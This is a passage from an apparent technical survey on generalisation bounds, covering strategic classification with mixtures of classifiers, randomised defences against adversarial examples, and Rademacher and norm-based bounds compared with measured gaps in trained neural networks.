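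A method that must return a member of the class can fail however many examples it gets. For $n$ examples, the constructed class contains only the classifiers with weak points near exactly $n$ of $3n$ inputs. The population consists of the $2n$ inputs on which one of these classifiers is safe. After $n$ examples, at least $2n$ of the $3n$ inputs are still unseen, and the learner must choose a classifier with $n$ weak points without knowing which unseen inputs belong to the population. If the population is chosen at random, at least half of these weak points fall inside it on average, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. Since no risk exceeds 1, the robust risk must then exceed 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7, which is how Montasser and colleagues state their result.

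A Rademacher complexity near 1/2 removes the usual justification for choosing the classifier with the lowest training error, though it does not prove that the problem is unlearnable. That justification rests on a uniform bound.

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, use the same kind of graph as Cohen and colleagues to describe the options of people who want approval. They prove, much as Sundaram and colleagues do, that the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $\hat d$ of the classifiers that result after people respond, not on that of the original class. According to Filmus and colleagues, Zhang and Conitzer also construct a case in which $\hat d$ can exceed the original VC dimension by any amount, but people's options differ from person to person there, whereas on the line everybody can move the same distance.

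Zhang and Conitzer also give an example in which the learner ignores the response. Half of the people have features $x_1$ and should be rejected, and half have $x_2$ and should be approved. People with $x_1$ can present $x_2$, and people with $x_2$ can present $x_3$. Ordinary training produces a classifier that accepts $x_2$, rejects $x_1$ and makes no errors on the original data. After deployment, everyone with $x_1$ presents $x_2$ and is accepted, so the risk is 1/2. A classifier that accepts only $x_3$ has strategic risk 0.

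The second classifier works because people with $x_1$ cannot present $x_3$. Imitation is transitive if whoever can imitate $x_2$ can also imitate everything $x_2$ can. For this case, Zhang and Conitzer give a bound that does not depend on the class of classifiers. Under transitivity, anyone who can imitate a person who gets approval also gets approval, so if the strategic classifiers can label a group in every way, nobody in the group can imitate anyone else in it. For example, if people can only understate their savings, one of any two people can always imitate the other, so $\hat d$ is at most 1. The bound is useless if very many people cannot imitate one another. In another example from Filmus and colleagues, people can move anywhere within their own unit interval, which makes imitation transitive, but the strategic VC dimension is again infinite.

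### Two theorems that the construction refutes

The first version of Geary and Gouk's paper, from February 2025, contained two theorems about strategic empirical risk minimisation, Theorem 3 for single classifiers and Theorem 4 for mixtures. Both limit the excess strategic risk, which is the strategic risk of the chosen classifier or mixture minus the lowest strategic risk available. The limit is twice the largest complexity that the loss class has under any one fixed response, plus an allowance for chance. With this limit, a lender would never need the complexity of the strategic loss class $F_{\mathrm{str}}$, which is difficult to find.

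The construction on the line shows that both theorems are false. Let $N=100{,}000$ people stand at the points $i+\frac13$, all equally likely and all deserving approval. Moving a distance of up to 1/3 has cost 0, and moving further has cost 3. Geary and Gouk code rejection as −1 and approval as +1, so a person gains only 2 by being approved instead of rejected, and nobody moves further than 1/3. The lender has $n=1{,}000$ examples.

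Let $T$ be the set of people who appear in the sample. After people respond, $f_T$ approves exactly the people in $T$, so its empirical strategic risk is 0 and strategic empirical risk minimisation may return it. As $T$ has at most 1,000 members, $f_T$ rejects at least 99,000 of the 100,000 people, and its strategic risk is at least 0.99. The classifier $f_{\mathrm{all}}$, whose set contains everyone, has strategic risk 0, so the excess risk of $f_T$ is at least 0.99.

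Next, find the complexity under a fixed response to a single classifier $f_U$. People in $U$ move to $i+x_U$ and the others stay where they are, whichever classifier the lender uses. Only $f_U$ accepts any of the points that people now present. Every other classifier has loss 1 on the whole sample, and $f_U$ has loss 1 on the examples outside $U$ and 0 on those in $U$. The two signed sums differ only by the signs of the examples in $U$, so the complexity is

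$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\max\Big\{0,\,-\!\sum_{i:\,z_i\in U}\sigma_i\Big\}=\frac1{2n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big|\sum_{i:\,z_i\in U}\sigma_i\Big|\le\frac1{2\sqrt n}.$$

Twice this is at most $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.032.

When people respond to a mixture, they may move to points that belong to different classifiers, but each point still belongs to at most one classifier. Any fixed response therefore divides the sample into groups, one for each classifier that accepts someone. The complexity is at most $1/n$ times the expected size of the largest group's signed sum. The square of the largest sum is at most the sum of the squares, whose mean is at most $n$, so the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$. Mixing does not raise the complexity under a fixed response. Twice the complexity is at most about 0.063, and since $f_T$ is also a mixture, with all its weight on one classifier, the excess risk is again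 at least 0.99.

| Quantity, for 1,000 examples | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit from Theorem 3, single classifiers | at most 0.032 |
| Limit from Theorem 4, mixtures | at most 0.063 |
| Actual excess strategic risk of $f_T$ | at least 0.99 |
| $2\mathfrak R_n(F_{\mathrm{str}})$ in the standard theorem | about 0.995 |

An allowance for chance of the usual size, below 0.1 here, does not come close to closing the gap between 0.063 and 0.99.

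The last row shows that the standard theorem still holds. If all 1,000 examples were different people, the strategic losses could take every pattern and the complexity would be exactly 1/2. On average, the sample contains about five pairs in which both examples are the same person, which lowers the complexity to 0.4975. The theorem then limits the gap to 0.995 plus the sampling term. This limit is vacuous, but it is close to the largest gap in the class, which is 0.990.

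$f_T$ only ties with $f_{\mathrm{all}}$, which also makes no training errors, so choosing $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ would have avoided the problem. The argument with $3n$ inputs shows that, for a different class, no method of choosing avoids it for every population. Suppose there are 3,000 people, the class contains only the classifiers $f_S$ for sets $S$ of exactly 2,000, and the population is the members of one such set. The classifier for that set has strategic risk 0. By the same count as before, every method that picks a single classifier from the class after 1,000 examples has an average strategic risk of at least 1/4 for some of these populations. The limit from Theorem 3 is still 0.032.

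### The exchange that fails

Write $L_\Delta(f)$ and $\hat L_\Delta(f)$ for the risk and empirical risk of $f$ when people respond according to $\Delta$. Each classifier's own response $\Delta_f$ is one of the possible responses, so it is true that

$$\mathbb E\,\sup_f\big(L_{\Delta_f}(f)-\hat L_{\Delta_f}(f)\big)\le\mathbb E\,\sup_\Delta\sup_f\big(L_\Delta(f)-\hat L_\Delta(f)\big).$$

If the supremum over $\Delta$ stood outside the expectation, symmetrisation would bound the rest by twice the largest complexity under a fixed response. Lemma 1 in the first version of Geary and Gouk's paper moves the supremum outside in this way. But the expectation of a supremum is at least the supremum of the expectations, and it can be strictly larger because the worst response may differ from sample to sample, so the exchange can lower the value. On the line, the right-hand side above is at least 0.99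 before the exchange and at most 0.063 after it.

The exchange fails even if the scored classifier is fixed. Suppose $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ scores everyone, but people respond to a mixture that puts weight 0.4 on $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ and 0.6 on $f_{\mathrm{rest}}$, the classifier for everyone outside the sample. A person in the sample can reach only one point with any chance of approval, the one that $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ accepts, and moves there. Everyone else can reach two such points and moves to the one with a 60% chance, which $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ rejects. So $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ makes no errors on the sample but errs on at least 99% of the population. For any response chosen in advance, the empirical risk of $f_{\mathrm{all}}$ is an unbiased estimate of its risk, so the expected gap is exactly 0, and the exchange would require a gap of at least 0.99 to be at most 0.

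Treating the response as fixed in advance is similar to picking a rule that happens to do well on the sample and then computing the bound as if the class contained only that rule. The lender chooses the classifier by looking at the sample, and people respond to that classifier, so their response also depends on the sample. A valid bound must hold simultaneously for all the responses that the lender's choice of classifier could cause.

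Geary and Gouk's revised version, from 2026, contains neither theorem and no other generalisation bound. It is about when mixing lowers the strategic risk.

### Mixtures whose subjects respond to the mixture

For ordinary data, a mixture's gap is a weighted average of its components' gaps. This no longer holds when people respond to the mixture, because the weights then affect what people present, as happened with the applicant who had a score of 630.

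Suppose a lender gives two rules equal weight, and certain approval is worth 2 units of effort. Passing only one rule gives a 50% chance of approval, which is worth 1 unit. Geary and Gouk identify three ways in which people then behave differently from people who face each rule separately, and call them dilution, deterrence and settling. The table gives an example of each.

| | The person's situation | Average chance of approval, facing each rule separately | Chance facing the mixture |
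|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | can pass either rule for 0.5, both only for 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Deterrence | can pass either rule for 1.5, both only for 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Settling | already passes one rule, can pass both for 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 |

In dilution, the person has the means to pass one of the rules but not both. In deterrence, spending 1.5 units is worthwhile for certain approval but not for a 50% chance. In settling, the person keeps the 50% chance they already have. Geary and Gouk prove that these cases, with a one-sided version of deterrence, account for the whole difference between the mixture's strategic risk and the average of the two rules' strategic risks. In all of them the mixture approves less often, so it makes fewer errors on people who deserve rejection and more on people who deserve approval. Mixing therefore helps only if most of those affected deserve rejection.

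In one of their synthetic examples, a cluster of people who deserve rejection has people who deserve approval on both sides. One threshold accepts everyone to the right of the cluster, and the other accepts everyone to the left. When either threshold is used alone, everyone in the cluster can move far enough to be accepted, and the strategic risk is 0.61. No point passes both thresholds, so an equal mixture gives people in the cluster only a 50% chance of acceptance. The mixture's risk is therefore 0.5, not the 0.61 obtained by averaging its components' risks.

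The example is less convincing as an argument for mixing. Geary and Gouk describe 0.61 as the lowest risk a single threshold can achieve, but this holds only for thresholds close to the middle cluster. Half the people deserve approval, so a threshold that nobody can reach also has a risk of 0.5. If thresholds can lie anywhere, the lender can move one outwards by the distance people are willing to travel. The lender then approves everyone on one side, rejects the middle, and is wrong only about the other side, a quarter of the population.

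Another of their examples does not have this weakness. People who deserve approval form a ball, people who deserve rejection form a ring around it, and the class consists of all rotations of one parabola. By symmetry, every classifier in the class has the same strategic risk, 0.43. The best equal mixture of two classifiers lowers this to 0.34, mainly through deterrence.

Mixtures can have a higher complexity than their components, although neither example so far shows this. Suppose that all 100,000 applicants deserve a loan and start out rejected, and that each can improve their file at a cost of 99.9995% of the value of a certain approval. For each applicant $j$, there is a rule that approves every improved file except that of applicant $j$. Under rule $j$, everyone except applicant $j$ improves their file and gets the loan, so the rule's strategic risk is 0.00001. With 1,000 examples, the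 complexity of the strategic loss class is below 0.002.

Suppose the lender now puts equal weight on the rules of all applicants outside the sample. Applicants in the sample are certain to get the loan if they improve their files, so they do. Every other applicant has a chance of about 1 in 99,000 that the lender draws the rule against them. That chance is enough to make the effort not worthwhile, so they do nothing and the lender rejects them. The mixture has an empirical strategic risk of 0 and a strategic risk of at least 0.99. By choosing which rules to include, the lender can produce any pattern of decisions on the sample, so the class of mixture losses has a complexity close to 1/2.

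The mixtures here behave like majority votes, because someone who acts only if the chance of approval is high enough turns a probability into a yes or a no, as a vote does. A class of majority votes can also have complexity 1/2 even though the classifiers that vote have almost none. In this example people have to be almost indifferent, since a risk of 1 in 99,000 changes their minds. Ordinary applicants would probably break the bound by less, but that is an assumption about people, and the convex-hull rule for fixed responses held without any such assumption.

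### Randomised defences against adversaries

Adversaries who know the mixture cause the same difficulty. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), the defender draws a classifier from a mixture, and the adversary looks for the perturbation with the highest expected loss under that mixture. The adversarial loss of the mixture is then a maximum of averages. It is no longer an average of maxima, as it is when the adversary attacks each classifier after the draw. The two are related by

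$$\max_{x'}\,\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,f(x',y)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\max_{x'}f(x',y).$$

If one change to an image fools the first of two classifiers and a different change fools the second, but no change fools both, each classifier has an adversarial loss of 1 and their equal mixture has a loss of 1/2. Pinot and colleagues use this to show that a mixture can do strictly better than any deterministic classifier. However, mixing also lets the adversary exploit the second classifier's weak points, and the weights have to be chosen so that attacks on the most populated regions are unlikely to succeed.

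*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points out that this result is for regularised adversaries. It proves that if the adversary can also randomise, the lowest risk that the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk that the adversary can force. This equality concerns a known population, so a defender with only a sample still needs a bound on the generalisation gap.

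Linearity would have made the mixture's adversarial risk equal to the average adversarial risk of its components. The inequality still guarantees that it is no higher than that average, so a uniform bound for the components limits it to their average adversarial training loss plus the usual margin. This doesn't bound the mixture's generalisation gap, because its own training loss may be well below the components' average. When the subjects are people who want approval, even the inequality can fail. Mixing two rules can deter a deserving applicant whom each would have approved on its own, so that neither approves the applicant and the loss rises from 0 to 1.

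### Measurements on three data sets

Geary and Gouk tested equal mixtures of two decision trees on data about card fraud (984 rows), financial distress (16,714 rows) and house prices (20,640 rows). They used trees because each subject's best response could be computed exactly. The usual smooth approximations to classifiers would have created interactions between the two components that the real classifiers do not have. For each data set, they collected a pool of near-optimal trees, drew 2,000 candidate mixtures at random and kept the one that performed best on the training data.

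The mixtures raised strategic accuracy over the best single tree in the pool by up to 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 8 on financial distress and 15 on house prices. The gains appear only when the cost of gaming is moderate. On the fraud data, the strategic risks of the two chosen trees summed to 7.2 points more than twice the best tree's risk, and mixing lowered that sum by 33.2 points. The difference is 26 points, and half of it is the 13-point gain. These figures favour the mixtures because they come from a single split of the data, at the cost level where the mixture's advantage on the validation set was largest. At one cost level on the financial data, the mixture did worse than the single tree.

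In a separate test with 30 trees per data set, Geary and Gouk tried every equally weighted mixture of a given number of trees. Accuracy rose sharply from one tree to two. Further trees raised it slightly on the fraud data and sometimes lowered it on the other two data sets. Training and test accuracy moved together, so choosing a mixture did not visibly overfit, despite the constructed examples.

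They also compared mixtures with a lender who uses a single tree and hides which one. At first the hidden tree did at least as well as the mixture. But when people shared their results, its accuracy on the fraud data fell below the mixture's within 100 observations, to what it would have been if the lender had published the tree. People's responses had changed although the classifier had not, so a bound computed for their first response would no longer have applied. A published mixture doesn't have this problem, because people have nothing more to find out about it.

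### Mixtures chosen before the data

If the lender fixes a finite list of mixtures before seeing the data, the union bound for a finite class of classifiers also applies to the strategic gaps, with the number of mixtures in place of the number of classifiers. It applies because, for each mixture $Q$ on the list, the loss of $Q$ on a person who responds to $Q$ is a fixed function of that person's original features and label, with values between 0 and 1.

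Suppose the lender has 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, and lists each classifier and every mixture of two with weights in whole per cent. The list has about 49 million entries, and for $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 1,000 classifiers alone. The bound covers only the entries on the list, so the lender cannot apply it to a new mixture made by averaging two of them, because people would respond differently to the new weights.

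This may explain why Geary and Gouk saw no overfitting. Thirty trees can form about a billion equally weighted mixtures of any size. With 60% of each data set used for training, the margin for the full list of mixtures is 3.4 points on the financial data, 3.1 on house prices and 14 on the much smaller fraud data. These margins apply to the plain error rate, but Geary and Gouk reported accuracy with the classes reweighted. The calculation also assumes that the trees do not depend on the training data, whereas they fitted theirs to the same data sets. A lender who wanted the guarantee would have to grow the trees on one part of the data and choose the mixture on another.

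An infinite set of mixtures is manageable if few people are close to indifferent. Suppose that every classifier rejects people's original features, that each person has one alternative to present, and that they present it if the mixture's chance of accepting it, $p$, is above a personal threshold $\theta$. The strategic loss jumps at $p=\theta$. As in the margin bound, one can replace the jump with a ramp of width $\gamma$ that never lies below the loss. The ramp differs from the loss only for people whose $p$ is within $\gamma$ of their threshold, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $1+1/\gamma$. Since $p$ is linear in $Q$, the convex-hull and contraction rules limit the strategic risk of every mixture to

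$$\text{average ramp loss on the sample}+2\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)\mathfrak R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the complexity of the classifiers on the alternatives, which are the same for every mixture. For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\gamma=0.2$, the complexity term is 0.22. In the example with the nearly worthless loans, everyone is within 0.2 of their threshold, so the average ramp loss is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it has to be.

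## Bounds computed for trained networks, set against measured gaps

The inventors of the constructed examples designed them to have complexity 1/2. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary neural networks also reach this value.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with each label replaced by one picked at random from the ten classes. They kept the architecture and training settings the same. The table gives their results for two convolutional architectures, Inception and AlexNet, and for fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units, all trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

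| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Gap in points | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 23.93 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.51% | 49.49 | 99.34% |

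Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Yet the networks fitted nearly every training label, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels.

This is almost the experiment that defines Rademacher complexity. A class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1/2, so $2\mathfrak R_n=1$ and the standard bound is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues give the complexity as about 1 because they use functions with values ±1. For Inception, the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points, and the measured gap is 14.

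The experiment shows only that the networks can fit the random labels they were trained on, whereas the complexity is an average over all labellings. But with 50,000 images, one random labelling gives a good estimate of that average. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ different examples with $d$ features. They project the examples onto a line on which no two coincide, and give each example a hidden unit with a threshold just below it. The unit outputs zero below its threshold and the distance from the threshold above it. The output weights can then be set one at a time, going up the line, because each new unit can correct its own example without affecting the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in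 the smallest network above.

The usual regularisation methods did not change the conclusion much. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted all the random labels, though AlexNet failed to converge. With true labels, removing both weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy by only about three points.

### Limiting the size of the weights

A bound that covers every network an architecture can express must also cover the networks that memorised random labels. If networks trained on true labels have smaller weights relative to their margins, a class with limited weights could exclude the memorising networks. The margin bound for linear scores already uses this approach, since it depends on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of features.

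For deep networks, the argument that removes one layer at a time brings in a limit on the norm of each layer and a factor of 2. An early bound of Neyshabur and colleagues therefore grew exponentially with depth, as Truong (2024) recounts in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduced this to the square root of the depth in 2018. They remove the layers from an exponential of the supremum, much as in the proof of Massart's lemma, so that the factors of 2 end up inside a logarithm. Let $M$ be the product of the limits on the Frobenius norms of $L$ layers, and let $Z=M\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$. Then, for ReLU networks and every $\lambda>0$,

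$$n\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\!\big(2^L\,\mathbb E_\sigma e^{\lambda Z}\big)\le\frac{L\ln2}\lambda+\mathbb E_\sigma Z+\frac{\lambda M^2}2\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2.$$

The last step uses the exponential inequality from the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, since reversing one coin changes $Z$ by at most $2M\|x_i\|$. With the best $\lambda$ and inputs no longer than $B$,

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac{BM\big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln2}\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

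For five layers, the factor in brackets is 3.6, compared with $2^5=32$. With 60,000 examples and two labels, the complexity term of the margin bound is about $0.03\,BM/\gamma$. This term is below 1 only if $BM$, the limit that the norms place on any score, is less than about 34 times the margin $\gamma$.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the spectral norm of each layer instead, which is the most that the layer can stretch any vector. Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of layer $i$. Choose a reference matrix for each layer before seeing the data, such as zero or the random starting weights. For each unit in layer $i$, take the length of the difference between its incoming weights and the reference weights, and let $b_i$ be the sum of these lengths. For ReLU networks, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and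 every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$P(\text{error})\le\frac{\#\{i:\text{margin}_i\le\gamma\}}n+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R\,\ln W}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right),\qquad R=\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $B$ is the root mean square length of the training inputs, $W$ is the width of the widest layer, and the margin is the score of the right label minus the highest score among the other labels. $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and some logarithms. The proof covers the possible weights of each layer with a finite set, as in the later adversarial bound of Xiao and colleagues, then applies chaining and the standard theorem.

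The product $\prod s_i$ limits how much the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. Dividing it by $\gamma$ is essential, because multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Nagarajan stresses in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) that a bound with the margin but without the norms would not be valid. The remaining factor of $R$ corrects for the number and shape of the layers.

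A network with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs shows how large these factors are. The weights entering each unit start at random values with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of those weights, a common choice for ReLU networks.

| Quantity before training | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Length of the output relative to the input, for a typical input | 0.16 |
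| Product of the spectral norms | 107 |
| Correction factor, with zero as the reference | 4,100 |
| Product of the Frobenius norms | 19 million |

With these norms, the bound could not be below 1 on MNIST's 60,000 images. Even if every image had the largest margin the spectral norms allow, $\sqrt2B\prod s_i$, the complexity term would be about $4{,}100/(\sqrt2\times245)\approx12$, before constants and logarithms. If the starting weights are the reference, the correction factor begins at zero and depends on how far training moves the weights.

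Bartlett and colleagues use the bound to compare learning problems and give no value for it. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not. Networks trained on true and random labels had similar raw margins, but after division by $RB/\sqrt n$ the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, so the bound distinguishes learning from memorising. The ranking of problems also looks sensible, with larger normalised margins for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of images into 100 classes, came out about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay had little visible effect.

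Neyshabur and colleagues soon derived a similar bound by PAC-Bayesian methods. Bartlett and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound is never smaller than their own. They also show that the complexity of the class grows at least in proportion to the product of spectral norms, so no proof can remove that product without changing the class.

### Bounds that grow with more data

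Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on different numbers of MNIST images, updating the weights after every image. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each when 99% of its training images had a margin of at least 10.

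As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell roughly like $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, which more than cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the bounds. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by almost two thirds and multiplies the bounds by nearly five. Bounds based on parameter counts are also very large, but they shrink as data are added.

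Measuring the weights from their starting values did not solve the problem, because that distance also grew, at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The distance between two networks trained from the same starting point on different samples grew too, so no other fixed reference point would help much. The bounds improved when each update used a larger batch of images. The growth therefore depends on the training settings, but it occurs under ordinary settings in which the networks generalise well.

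### A class in which every classifier is good

One might hope to fix this by leaving out every classifier that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter construct an example in which even that is not enough. Each input has a short informative part $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a long noisy part $\xi$ with $D$ independent normal coordinates of mean zero and variance $32/D$. The squared length of $\xi$ is about 32. A single step of gradient descent from zero gives a linear classifier with the weights

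$$w=\Big(2nu,\;\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\xi_i\Big).$$

On a new example, the informative part contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin. The noisy part contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 for $D=1000n$. With this $D$, the classifier errs on about 0.004% of new examples. The weights also include the noise from each training example, which adds about 32 to that example's margin and raises it to about 36.

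Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes the copy in the weights subtract 32. The margin becomes about −28, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. For nearly every sample $S$, the class of classifiers that training can return therefore contains one, trained on the reverse of $S$, with an empirical risk of 1 on $S$ and a true risk of 0.004%.

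A two-sided uniform bound, one on $|L(f)-\hat L_n(f)|$, has to allow for this difference of almost 1. The bound need not hold on a set of unlikely samples, but that set must be the same for all classifiers. If the set has a probability of at most 1/4, then with a probability of at least 1/2 it contains neither the sample nor its reverse.

The empirical risk here overestimates the true risk, which is harmless. Every classifier in the class has a low risk, so the largest value of $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$ is tiny. The standard theorem limits only this difference, but its bound is still vacuous. Symmetrisation bounds the expected largest deviation in either direction by $2\mathfrak R_n$, and the expected largest value of $\hat L_n(f)-L(f)$ is close to 1, so the complexity must be close to 1/2. The classifiers that were wrong at finitely many credit scores had the same problem. Nagarajan and Kolter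 acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

Limiting the norm of the weight vector doesn't help either. The vector has length $6\sqrt n$ and the inputs have length about 5.7, so with a margin of 36 the complexity term of the linear margin bound is about $2\times6\times5.7/36=1.9$ for every sample size.

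To get closer to real training, Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the training sets had between 4,000 and 65,000 points. The test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny irregularities near the training points, which hardly affect new data but make uniform bounds useless. This is unproven for real images, and they leave open whether uniform bounds could work for networks trained with explicit weight decay.

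### Bounding a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the example but propose applying the uniform bound to a different classifier. Let $\hat f$ be the learned classifier and $Q$ any classifier or mixture that may depend on the data. The expected gap of $\hat f$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\hat f)-L(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[L(Q)-\hat L_n(Q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat L_n(Q)-\hat L_n(\hat f)\big].$$

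Only the middle term needs a uniform bound. The substitute $Q$ should have a similar risk but keep fewer details of the sample, even if it fits the sample slightly less well.

The example uses strings of, say, 40 bits, labelled by whether at most half the bits are 1. The learned classifier follows this rule except on new strings that reverse every bit of a training string. With 10,000 training strings its risk is below one in a hundred million, but training on the reversed strings would have produced a classifier that is wrong on every string in the original sample, so a two-sided uniform bound is again nearly vacuous.

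The substitute is a mixture of classifiers, formed by redrawing the first $k$ bits of every training string at random for each prediction, with labels to match. It has the same average risk as $\hat f$. An opposite string causes an error only if the random bits match it, so the mixture's losses are tiny on every sample, including the opposite one. Massart's lemma then gives a small complexity, and the resulting formula bounds the expected gap by 7 percentage points for $k=20$ and 0.2 points for $k=25$.

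The reply shows that uniform bounds can still supply much of the argument when they fail for the learned classifier itself. But this requires the right substitute, and Negrea and colleagues use detailed knowledge of the problem to find it. In their other example, linear regression with more features than observations, the substitute is trained on labels without noise, which nobody has in practice. The argument can also become circular, because if $Q$ keeps no information about the sample, the middle term is just the expected gap that one wanted to bound. For a network trained on real images, it is not obvious what information $Q$ should discard.

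### Ranking networks by their complexity

A bound can be far too large and still be larger for networks with larger gaps. The usual test of this is Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of trained networks that the bound puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 means the bound orders every pair correctly, and a negative value means it orders more pairs wrongly than correctly.

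Jiang and colleagues used this test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared more than 40 measures, according to *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020). They varied settings such as batch size, learning rate, width and depth. Measures of flatness, which describe how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best. The product of spectral norms did badly and tended to be larger for networks with smaller gaps.

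A high overall correlation may be due to a single setting. If deeper networks in the collection have larger gaps, a measure that merely counts layers will correlate well with the gap, although it cannot distinguish two networks of equal depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed $\tau$ for groups of networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results. The organisers of a later contest adopted this approach, as *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) explains. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls it only a partial remedy. A further test, which *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also uses, is whether a measure provides any information about the gap once the training settings are known.

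A measure with a good average score can also fail completely in some cases. In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues argued that a measure should work in every group of networks, and proposed judging it by its worst result. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied this standard to medical images. Many measures had the worst possible score in at least one comparison of settings. Measures based on flatness and on paths through the network performed best, and those based on Frobenius norms performed worst.

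Flatness remains a good predictor of the generalisation gap in newer work. In *Flatness After All?* (2025), a measure that roughly counts the directions in which the loss has noticeable curvature had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the gap, so it ordered about 92% of pairs of networks correctly. Approximations that take less compute reached 0.78 and 0.68.

A measure can rank every network correctly and still give no usable limit on any gap, because multiplying it by a million leaves $\tau$ unchanged. A correlation also doesn't show that reducing the measure would reduce the gap. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, which used linear classifiers on MNIST, better preprocessing halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The two norms refer to different features, so this violates no theorem, but someone who chose the classifier with the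 smaller norm would have chosen the worse one.

Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for networks that can fit arbitrary labels, no bound that uses only the training data and the trained network can be close to the true risk for every population and every training method. The same training data and network, with no training errors, can come from a population where the network's predictions are always right or from one where the labels are coin flips that it has memorised. The bound must be at least about 1/2 to be valid for the coin flips, and it has the same value for the other population, where the true risk is 0. If the bound may also use the training method, a similar limit applies to methods that learn well on some populations. The theorem does not exclude a bound that is tight for the images and training methods people use, but such a bound needs an assumption about them.

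### Bounds below 1, and bounds for transformers

By 2026 norm-based Rademacher bounds had become non-vacuous for some very wide networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure complexity by

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|,$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units, $v_j$ is the output weight of unit $j$, and $w_j-w_j^{(0)}$ is the change in its incoming weights during training. Earlier bounds used separate norms for the two layers. The difference matters if training changes only a few units. Suppose that only one of $2^{18}$ units moves, by a distance of 1, and all output weights are $1/\sqrt m$. The product of the separate norms is 1, but $\kappa$ is only $1/512$. Their complexity bound has a further term for the random network at the start,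 and depends on the width explicitly only through logarithms.

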